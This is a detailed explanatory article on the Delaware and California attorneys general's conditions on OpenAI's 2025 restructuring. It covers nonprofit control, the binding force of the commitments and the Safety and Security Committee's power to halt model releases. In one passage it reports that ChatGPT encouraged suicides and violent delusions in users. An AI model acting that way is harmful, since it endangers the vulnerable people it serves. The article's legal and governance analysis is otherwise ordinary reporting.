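# The Delaware and California attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and the oversight they created

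## Why did two state attorneys general have a say in OpenAI's restructuring?

A charity controls OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 the company finished reorganising so that it could offer investors ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers, had examined the plan for more than a year. Each agreed not to oppose it in return for about twenty commitments on nonprofit control, safety and reporting.

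The attorneys general of California and Delaware both became involved through charity law, which is an unusual way for a state to gain a role in AI safety. Their conditions are set out in two documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and OpenAI's nonprofit entered into a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a Statement of No Objection the next day (the Delaware statement).

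### A business under a charity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a research laboratory. They incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit with no stockholders but ran it from California, where it registered to do business a month later. Its founding certificate, quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. Its mission, as currently worded, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

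Donors gave $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), but by 2019 the organisation estimated it would need about $10 billion. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

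To make this work, the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing into the subsidiary. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners later argued that the transfer was lawful only because the charity's board kept control of those assets. If they were right, ending that control would reopen the question of whether charitable property had been transferred to private owners. OpenAI says the nonprofit received fair value in 2019 through a stake that independent valuers priced.

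The nonprofit's control was already in doubt in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned after most of the staff threatened to quit, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) recounts.

By 2024 investors wanted a more conventional company. OpenAI had promised them that it would convert within two years or let them take their money back, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). It chose to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance that purpose with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Only stockholders, not the public, can sue directors for failing to do so.

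### Why attorneys general supervise charities

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for misusing its money, as a company's owners can, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous and ill-defined to sue for themselves. American states make the attorney general responsible for bringing such cases. This duty comes from the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and California has since written it into statute.

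Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which follows from the mission OpenAI wrote for itself. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a corporation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the corporation's assets.

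California's authority comes from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation. It also covers nonprofits formed in other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI did both.

The extent of California's authority was open to dispute. The internal affairs doctrine holds that the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal matters, which would leave the conduct of OpenAI's board to Delaware. The petitioners argued that the doctrine does not apply where another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute, and that OpenAI had built up its assets while based in California. OpenAI chose not to contest the issue, and its lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the question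 was not worth addressing while the company was cooperating with both offices. In October, OpenAI signed the memorandum, which names the nonprofit as one of the out-of-state charities that the Act covers (California Department of Justice, 2025).

### The review, October 2024 to October 2025

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, after press reports that OpenAI was planning to convert. In a letter to the company's lawyers that Axios obtained, she asked to examine the terms of any transaction "prior to its consummation". On 6 December, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general in California, wrote to ask how OpenAI meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth, and wanted an answer by 8 January. Bonta's office seems to have begun investigating earlier, in the spring of 2024, since he describes an investigation of a year and a half in the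 California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

Under the plan OpenAI published on 27 December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in it, valued by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

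The plan's opponents wanted different things. Some wanted the charity paid properly for what it was giving up. The consumer group Public Citizen had been writing to both attorneys general since Altman's dismissal and return. Robert Weissman of the group thought OpenAI should stop calling itself a nonprofit and pay an entirely separate charity for control. He put the price at $30 billion or more. The model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993 and, under pressure from regulators, funded two independent foundations with over $3 billion.

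A coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity invoked the same precedent in a January 2025 letter to Bonta, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). It followed up with a formal petition on 9 April. By then it had about 60 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The coalition asked Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring, and have the charity's assets valued in full and moved to independent nonprofits.

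OpenAI's rivals also opposed the conversion, for their own reasons. Meta urged Bonta to stop it. Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, was already suing OpenAI when he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit because it did not see how the action served the state's public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

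The other objection was that no price could justify the nonprofit giving up control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), addressed to both attorneys general, was signed by ten former OpenAI employees, three Nobel laureates and several law professors. It compares the restructuring to a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. The money might do some good, but it would not serve the purpose for which donors had given.

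The signatories also argued that the two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI's development of AGI only because a charity controlled it. Without the charity's control, the two offices would supervise a grant-making foundation with a large shareholding, while the technology passed to directors who answered to stockholders. This seems to me the argument the offices had most reason to take personally, because it concerned their own authority.

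On 5 May 2025 OpenAI conceded that its nonprofit would keep control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission, and the caps on profit would be removed. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The two accounts agree that the attorneys general's offices helped bring about the change, though each side had an interest in telling it that way.

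Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) describes the new plan as "not a sale or a conversion" and says the petitioners were asking Bonta to stop something nobody was proposing any more. This was a fair answer on the December plan, since OpenAI had dropped the part the petitioners most objected to. The lawyers also dismissed the health-care precedents because those cases rested on a statute about health facilities. Their response was weaker on the complaint that the board had failed to use the control it already had. In reply, they cited improvements since 2023, including five new independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

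The debate then turned to price and terms. Jennings's office retained independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction. The office wanted to ensure that the safety mission came ahead of the business's financial interests, that the nonprofit kept control, and that the nonprofit was treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. In September OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. By 28 October, when the deal closed, both offices had recorded that they would not object.

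### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, which Fortune valued at about $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Those figures imply that OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion.

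The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

It is hard to say whether this was a good bargain for the charity. The Foundation's stake was worth much more than the roughly $30 billion the press had reported in January 2025, though part of the difference came from a rise in OpenAI's valuation. But the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the number of shares under the warrant, and without both an outsider cannot calculate whether the charity gained or lost overall.

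The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N common stock. Its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough for control, but the Class N shares carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a right to remove them. While the Foundation holds these shares, OpenAI Group also needs its written approval to change the company's mission, sell the business or issue more Class N stock. The Foundation would therefore keep the power to appoint directors even if its ordinary shares, and with them its claim on profits, fell to a much smaller fraction of the company.

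The table compares the three arrangements, drawing mainly on the analysis by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | Board of the new company | Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Place of the mission | Ahead of profit | In the balance with other interests | Ahead of profit on safety and security only |
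| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent (press reports), plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion (press reports) | 26 percent, about $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| Attorneys general's reach | Whole business, through the nonprofit | Nonprofit only | Foundation's control rights, plus the conditions |

Class N control has limits. Holders of two-thirds of the stock can also remove directors, although other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so all but one of the people who could dismiss the company's directors were company directors themselves. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer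 (2025), arguing that it had never imposed its values on the business. The failed dismissal of Altman can be read as evidence for or against that view, since the board tried to exert control but did not succeed.

### A decision not to sue

Jennings and Bonta could ask a court to stop the restructuring, but OpenAI could go ahead unless a court did so. They had less power than a licensing authority, which can keep a company out of business by withholding its consent. News reports often overstated their power by saying that OpenAI needed the two states' approval. Fortune, for example, wrote in April 2025 that the plan "requires approval" from both. In the California memorandum, Bonta agrees that the attorney general "shall not object", and he told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. Neither office certified OpenAI's models as safe or gave the company permission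 to build them.

The threat of a lawsuit gave the attorneys general considerable leverage because OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its lawyers had told Bonta in May that recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes". Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could do damage if it lasted into January. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of its discussions with the two offices.

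Going to court was also risky for the attorneys general. No court had ruled on how far California's authority over OpenAI extended, and a defeat might have left both states with no commitments. Their deal with OpenAI also left others free to sue. The day after the restructuring closed, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to continue the legal fight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

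The deadline gave the two offices leverage only until the deal closed. After that, they could no longer hold up the money and had to rely on their ordinary powers over charities or on what OpenAI had already agreed to in writing.

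## What did OpenAI promise, and whom do the promises bind?

The two states recorded almost the same commitments in different legal forms. California has a contract with OpenAI's nonprofit, while Delaware has a statement by its attorney general that she would not object to the restructuring, subject to conditions. OpenAI Group is not a party to the California contract, so most of its duties are indirect.

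### A contract and a conditional statement

The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum is six pages long, with 28 numbered paragraphs. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state. Renny Hwang signed for the charity, OpenAI, Inc., as the Foundation was then called, but was deputy general counsel of the operating company that the charity controls. Both signatories confirm in paragraph 26 that they had authority to bind their side.

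Paragraphs 1 to 21 of the memorandum contain OpenAI's commitments, under the heading "Representations". Lawyers usually use that word for statements of fact that persuade the other side to sign, not for promises about future conduct, but the memorandum includes both. Paragraph 8 describes a provision of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules. Paragraph 17 is a promise to publish reports. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had only been describing its plans, because the words "It is therefore agreed" come directly before the list.

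Delaware's document takes a different form from California's. In 80,000 Hours' November 2025 podcast *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's assessment of the deal, said that California's is "an actual memorandum of understanding that's signed by both parties", while Delaware's is a statement of non-objection, contingent on OpenAI doing what the statement lists. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the commitments as a condition of issuing the statement and mentions no signature by OpenAI. On that evidence, the statement is a public official's conditional decision rather than a contract. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls it a "settlement", although Jennings had not filed a lawsuit.

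The form affects what each state can do if OpenAI breaks a term. California can claim a breach of contract. Jennings can argue that a broken condition removes the basis for her decision, but the restructuring has already happened, so she would probably have to rely on her authority over charities.

The contents differ much less. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that 19 of California's 21 paragraphs of commitments have a counterpart in Delaware's document. Only California's has paragraphs on keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state and on the charitable assets there. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state.

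The two offices also relied on different assurances that the price was fair. According to Whitmer, the Delaware statement depends on Jennings's own financial advisers finding the terms fair to the nonprofit. In paragraph 22 of the memorandum, Bonta relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view".

### How the duties reach OpenAI Group

The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but "the Parties" are only the nonprofit and the attorney general. OpenAI Group could hardly have signed on 27 October, because it filed its certificate of incorporation the next day. The limited liability company that preceded it could have signed but did not, and the parties did not require the new company to join once it existed.

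Several paragraphs nonetheless concern things that only OpenAI Group can do, such as publishing its annual report. The natural reading is that the Foundation has promised to make the company do them. If the company fails to, the Foundation is in breach, but the company has broken no promise to California unless some other document binds it.

Such a document exists for some commitments. The table shows where the memorandum names one and gives the paragraph numbers as Not For Private Gain matched them.

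| Commitment | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Document named as binding OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove directors | 2 | 1 | Terms of the Class N stock |
| Same mission as the Foundation | 3 | 2 | Certificate of incorporation |
| Publishing the OpenAI Charter | 4 | 3 | None |
| Foundation's written approval for six acts | 7 | 5 | Certificate and other deal documents |
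| Mission-only rule on safety and security | 8 | 6 | Certificate of incorporation |
| Safety and Security Committee's approval right | 9 | 7 | Contract with the Foundation |
| Reducing risks to teens and others | 12 | 10 | None |
| Staff and technology for the Foundation | 13 | 11 | Support and Services Agreement |
| Majority of independent directors | 15 | 13 | None |
| Governance policies and board committees | 16 | 14 | None |
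| Annual public report | 17 | 15 | None |

The certificate of incorporation is the strongest of these documents. It governs OpenAI Group's directors, whoever they are, and is public. The contracts with the Foundation also bind the company, but the attorney general is not a party to them and OpenAI has not published them. The Foundation would have to enforce them itself, against a company where most of the directors also sit on the Foundation's board.

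The same difficulty is worse where the memorandum names no document. The promise then depends on the Foundation's willingness to use its power over OpenAI Group's board, and nearly everyone who would have to discipline that board sits on it. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told the newsletter Obsolete that the Foundation's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the two attorneys general can enforce. Paragraph 5 restates that duty. A director who ignored a broken commitment because it suited the business would therefore risk enforcement of that duty, in addition to a contract claim against the Foundation.

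California can sue OpenAI Group even though the company is not a party to the contract. Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which can apply to a company that has signed no agreement.

### Control over directors and structure

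The Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors is the central commitment on control, though OpenAI had its own reasons to offer it. In February 2025, while Musk was bidding for the nonprofit's assets, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover. Companies often use these powers to entrench their founders. Not For Private Gain cites the report and argues that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Class N stock that carries the appointment power chiefly protects those directors from large investors such as Microsoft.

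The Foundation's 26 percent stake protects directors well against removal by other investors. Removing a director takes a two-thirds vote, so if the Foundation votes against it, the other investors need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares.

Paragraph 7 contains the Foundation's vetoes over a new mission, a sale of the business and more Class N stock. It adds three others. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

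- amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
- create or issue other stock that carries a vote in electing directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

Each veto blocks a way of weakening the Foundation without openly removing it. For instance, if another investor received new Class N stock, the Foundation would have to share its power to choose directors. The vetoes do not cover budgets, products or the choice of chief executive, which the nonprofit could decide itself before the restructuring. Apart from the six vetoes, the Foundation now has a direct say only in the company's safety decisions, through its Safety and Security Committee.

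Paragraph 14 limits the overlap between the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's. Within a year, at least one "current NFP director" must serve only on the Foundation's board, in addition to Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The word "current" suggests that someone already on the Foundation's board would have to leave OpenAI Group's. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary calls only for two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on both boards, so the second could be a new director. Under either version, most of the Foundation's directors could stay on both boards.

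Those directors must take annual training on the duties they owe to each board. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provide the training together, so an employee of the business helps teach the charity's directors how to keep those duties separate.

OpenAI Group's board must also have a majority of independent directors, which Delaware law does not otherwise require. Under paragraph 15, employees and managers do not count as independent, nor does anyone whose relationships or interests could compromise their judgment. But the board itself decides whether a director has such a conflict.

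This leaves the board room for generous decisions. Obsolete listed three directors, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. Altman is an employee, so he does not count as independent on any reading. If the other three did not count either, independent directors would not be a majority. Whitmer was more hopeful because the test goes beyond the usual question of whether a director works for the company, which gives the attorneys general grounds for a challenge. But a challenge would be hard to win, because they would probably have to show that the board could not reasonably have found the director independent, not merely that they disagreed.

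Under paragraph 16, only directors who pass the same self-administered independence test may sit on the committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. This at least keeps Altman off the committee that deals with executive pay.

### Firm duties and loose ones

Some of these commitments are easy to check. The Foundation must approve a sale in writing, and the deadline for the second nonprofit-only director fell on a known date. Other commitments leave OpenAI so much discretion that a breach would be hard to prove.

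OpenAI's promise to stay in California is conditional. In the California Department of Justice's announcement on the day of the deal, Bonta gave the promise as much prominence as safety and charitable assets. But paragraph 1 makes it subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. OpenAI could move to Texas, after giving notice, if the directors concluded in good faith that the mission required it. The passages on new jobs and tax revenue are in the recitals, which give background, and not among the commitments.

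Obsolete quotes Altman as saying publicly that he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued, although the Wall Street Journal had reported that executives were discussing an exit. Whatever Altman said in that conversation is not part of the deal, because paragraph 25 excludes any understanding, "oral or otherwise", that is not in the text.

The promise on young users is even looser. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment. The memorandum is much milder. It commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" and sets no standard for what those measures must achieve. OpenAI would be in breach if it stopped all such work, but might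 not be if it did the work badly. The word "continue" also implies that OpenAI was already doing what was needed.

The commitments on the mission are firmer but still allow later changes. Paragraph 3 makes OpenAI Group's mission identical to the Foundation's. The Foundation's mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which fixes it at closing but not afterward. The Delaware Department of Justice's version, that the mission "will remain in place after the recapitalization", is slightly stronger. In practice the Foundation could not change its mission quietly, because OpenAI Group's mission would have to change to match, and the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to that.

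Paragraph 4 concerns the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, or corporate charter. Its best-known principle is a pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that keeping the Charter was one of the main concessions. But paragraph 4 only requires OpenAI Group to publish it. The paragraph describes the principles as those the company "will use to execute the Mission", but doesn't specify when the pledge would apply or who would decide.

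Not For Private Gain's lawyers concluded that the pledge would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. Whitmer still thought the reference useful because it gives the attorneys general a published standard for judging whether the company is serving its mission. That seems right, but an attorney general seems unlikely to sue to make OpenAI help a competitor.

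### How long the promises last

The memorandum has no expiry date. Under paragraph 27, it can end only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it by giving notice. Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California, and paragraph 20 uses "his/her" for the attorney general, which suggests that the drafters expected it to remain in force after he left office.

Bonta's commitment is more conditional. He agreed not to object to the deal, but under paragraph 22 his agreement depends on the Foundation's board approving it, OpenAI having withheld no material facts, and no material change in the business making OpenAI's information out of date. In paragraph 28 he states that he relies solely on what OpenAI told his office, knows of nothing contradicting it, and gives up none of his rights. He can therefore still object if OpenAI misled his office.

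The condition about material change is harder to interpret, because it has no end date. If it applies indefinitely, Bonta could withdraw his agreement almost whenever he liked, since OpenAI's business changes materially every few months. A court would more likely confine the condition to the short period between signing and closing, when a late change could have undermined his decision. Withdrawing after closing would also achieve little by itself, because he would still need a judge willing to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on.

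Some of the Foundation's most important rights could end long before the memorandum does. The Foundation keeps its power over directors and its six vetoes only while it holds the Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 its board decides whether to give up that stock. The memorandum sets no test for that decision. Surrendering the stock is not named among the events that require a 21-day notice, although it would probably count as a change of control.

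If the board surrendered them, the mission-only rule would still be in OpenAI Group's certificate, but the Foundation could no longer veto its removal. Charity law is the main obstacle to a surrender. The directors would have to explain how giving away control of the company served the mission, and either attorney general could challenge their explanation in court.

### First reactions

Supporters emphasised that the charity would stay in charge while the company raised money. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, welcomed a deal that kept a nonprofit in control and gave OpenAI the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Altman said that OpenAI would "operate more like a normal company" but remain "bound to that mission" (Swift, 2025). Jennings made the narrower claim that OpenAI had accepted a structure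 in which safety and security come first. Her claim is the closest to the text, which puts the mission ahead of profit only on those issues.

Critics disagreed partly because they compared the deal with different things. Not For Private Gain called it a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Whitmer thought it was clearly better than that plan, harder to defend when compared with OpenAI's existing structure, and "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it largely consistent with the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit board was nominally in control but mostly deferred to Altman.

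Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases. He had less confidence in the Foundation's power to dismiss directors, because the boards shared members.

Critics objected most strongly to what the two documents left out. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded it. Under the new terms, Microsoft has rights to commercialise AGI until 2032. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss", and neither attorney general's conditions reversed it or restored the profit caps. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI might be among the worst-performing nonprofits in history for the public, because it had given up so much future profit.

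Garrison Lovely raised a more basic legal objection in Obsolete. Experts had repeatedly told him that OpenAI should have to prove the restructuring would advance its mission, but the memorandum contains no finding that it would.

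## Can the Safety and Security Committee stop a model release?

On paper, the committee can order OpenAI Group to hold back a model, even one that has passed the company's own safety tests, and the company's directors may not count lost revenue as a reason to refuse. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested two delays and met no resistance. The limits of its power are unclear because OpenAI has not published the documents that define them.

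### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI created the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training its next leading model (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, led it. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of security and alignment science, so some members were reviewing their own work. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

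As a result of the review, the committee became an independent oversight committee of the board on 16 September 2024, with Kolter as chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The announcement named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, and no employees. Altman had left the committee. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) described the committee's powers as growing from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches.

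At first, the committee and the board shared the power to delay a release. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". By February 2025, OpenAI's update on its voluntary safety commitments described the power to delay as the committee's own (OpenAI, 2025).

The Delaware Department of Justice, which calls the committee "a critical decision maker", required it to stay with the nonprofit rather than move to the new company's board in the restructuring. Its members therefore act as directors of a charity when they review a model, and the two attorneys general can hold them to the charity's mission. But when the deal closed, three of the committee's four members (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also joined the board of OpenAI Group, the company whose releases they could halt.

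The conditions protect the committee's powers better than its membership. Under paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the chair must not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and Kolter was to be chair at closing. After closing, the Foundation's board can replace him or any other member without giving the Attorney General advance notice. The memorandum does not set the number of members or require any of them to know about AI safety.

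### A resolution, a contract and a memorandum

The committee's original authority comes from a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024, a resolution that every director signs instead of meeting. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it, which describes the committee's task as "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and its controlled affiliates in developing and deploying models.

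That resolution was enough while the nonprofit's board managed the whole business. OpenAI Group now has its own board, and a committee of another corporation's directors has no automatic power over the company. Paragraph 9 therefore requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The word "effective" could mean that the right must actually work, or that the committee approves releases in effect, without a formal vote. Paragraph 9 also requires the right to be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring, which the public knows only in outline. If the committee had previously reviewed only major launches, OpenAI Group could argue that other releases don't need the committee's approval.

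Paragraph 11 also gives the committee the power to require mitigation measures, up to halting the release of a model. The committee can use this power even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Without the quoted words, OpenAI Group could object to an order by showing that it had followed its own rules.

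An approval right is stronger than a power to halt when the committee is divided or slow. A two-to-two split among the four members would block a release that needs their approval, but would let it go ahead if they only had the power to halt it. The memorandum provides for both powers without explaining how they interact.

| Source of authority | What it gives the committee | Who can change it | Published? |
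|---|---|---|---|
| Written consent of September 2024 | Oversight of safety practices in development and deployment | The Foundation's board, after notifying California of any material change | No |
| Contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Approval right over the company's safety actions | The two parties, who must promptly send California any material amendment | No |
| Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum | Power to require mitigations, up to halting a release | The Foundation and California's attorney general, by agreement | Yes |

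It is unclear how much of the committee's authority the Foundation could change by itself. Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority, which implies that it can make such changes. But under paragraph 9, the committee will have the authority it received in 2024, so a change that left it unable to block a release would probably violate that paragraph even if the Foundation gave notice.

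The committee's authority also depends on the Foundation keeping control of the company. The written consent covers "controlled affiliates", and OpenAI Group might no longer be one if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract would remain in force after a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or earlier.

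### The mission-only rule

Halting a release would usually cost OpenAI Group money, so it matters what its directors may consider when they receive such an order. Delaware law normally requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests, which gives them wide freedom. Under that rule, if a model would bring in billions of dollars but might help someone attack a power grid, the directors could weigh the money against the danger and release it. Delaware law would protect their decision if they were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

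Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI Group's directors must ask only whether a decision on safety and security issues helps to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

The drafters based the rule on section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which puts a corporation's board in charge of its business unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. OpenAI Group's certificate does so in Article III, which also contains the company's mission. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain had warned that the new company's directors would owe no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate changed the default. The attorneys general restored that duty only for safety and security decisions, whereas the earlier limited liability company's operating agreement had imposed it for every kind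 of decision.

A stockholder could still challenge the rule by arguing that a certificate cannot set aside the balancing duty, which comes from section 365 of the same law. The drafters presumably cited section 141(a) with that argument in mind.

The rule also makes it harder for OpenAI Group to relabel a safety dispute as a business matter. It covers "all actions and decisions" that committee members take in that role, and how OpenAI Group's board responds to them. Not For Private Gain treats these words as part of the definition of a safety and security issue. If that is right, the committee's involvement is enough to make the rule apply. The rule also helps the three members who sit on both boards, who would otherwise owe stockholders a duty that conflicted with their duty to the charity.

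But the mission is broad enough to justify almost any release. Directors can argue that the public will benefit from a new model, that OpenAI needs the revenue to build AGI safely, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. Each of these arguments appeals to the mission but also favours the business, and a court would struggle to tell whether the directors believed it. Written reasons from the time of the decision would help, and Not For Private Gain asks the attorneys general to insist on them for important choices such as releasing a model.

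The group also worries that the Foundation's warrant rewards rapid growth, so that caution could cost the charity a great deal of money. Committee members might persuade themselves that both a richer Foundation and a faster release serve the mission.

### A release, step by step

Before OpenAI Group releases a new model, its employees test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group studies the results and judges whether the model has crossed one of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and the committee oversees them.

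OpenAI changed the testing stage in August 2026, when it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The committee can no longer turn to a single team focused mainly on those risks. There is still a reasonable case for the change. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that people can file warnings with a central team and nobody acts on them, and that specialists may do better work alongside the engineers.

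OpenAI's leaders then brief the committee. In 2024 the company promised briefings on the safety evaluations for "major model releases", regular reports on current and future models, and reports on problems that appear after release. It did not define "major". The committee depends on the company for nearly all its evidence because the conditions give it no testers of its own.

After hearing the evidence, the committee can let the release go ahead, ask for more data, or require a change, such as restricting the model's most dangerous features to customers the company has vetted. It can also delay or halt the release. OpenAI Group's contract with the Foundation requires it to comply. The company's employees report to Altman, not the committee, so in practice he or the company's board would have to pass the order on.

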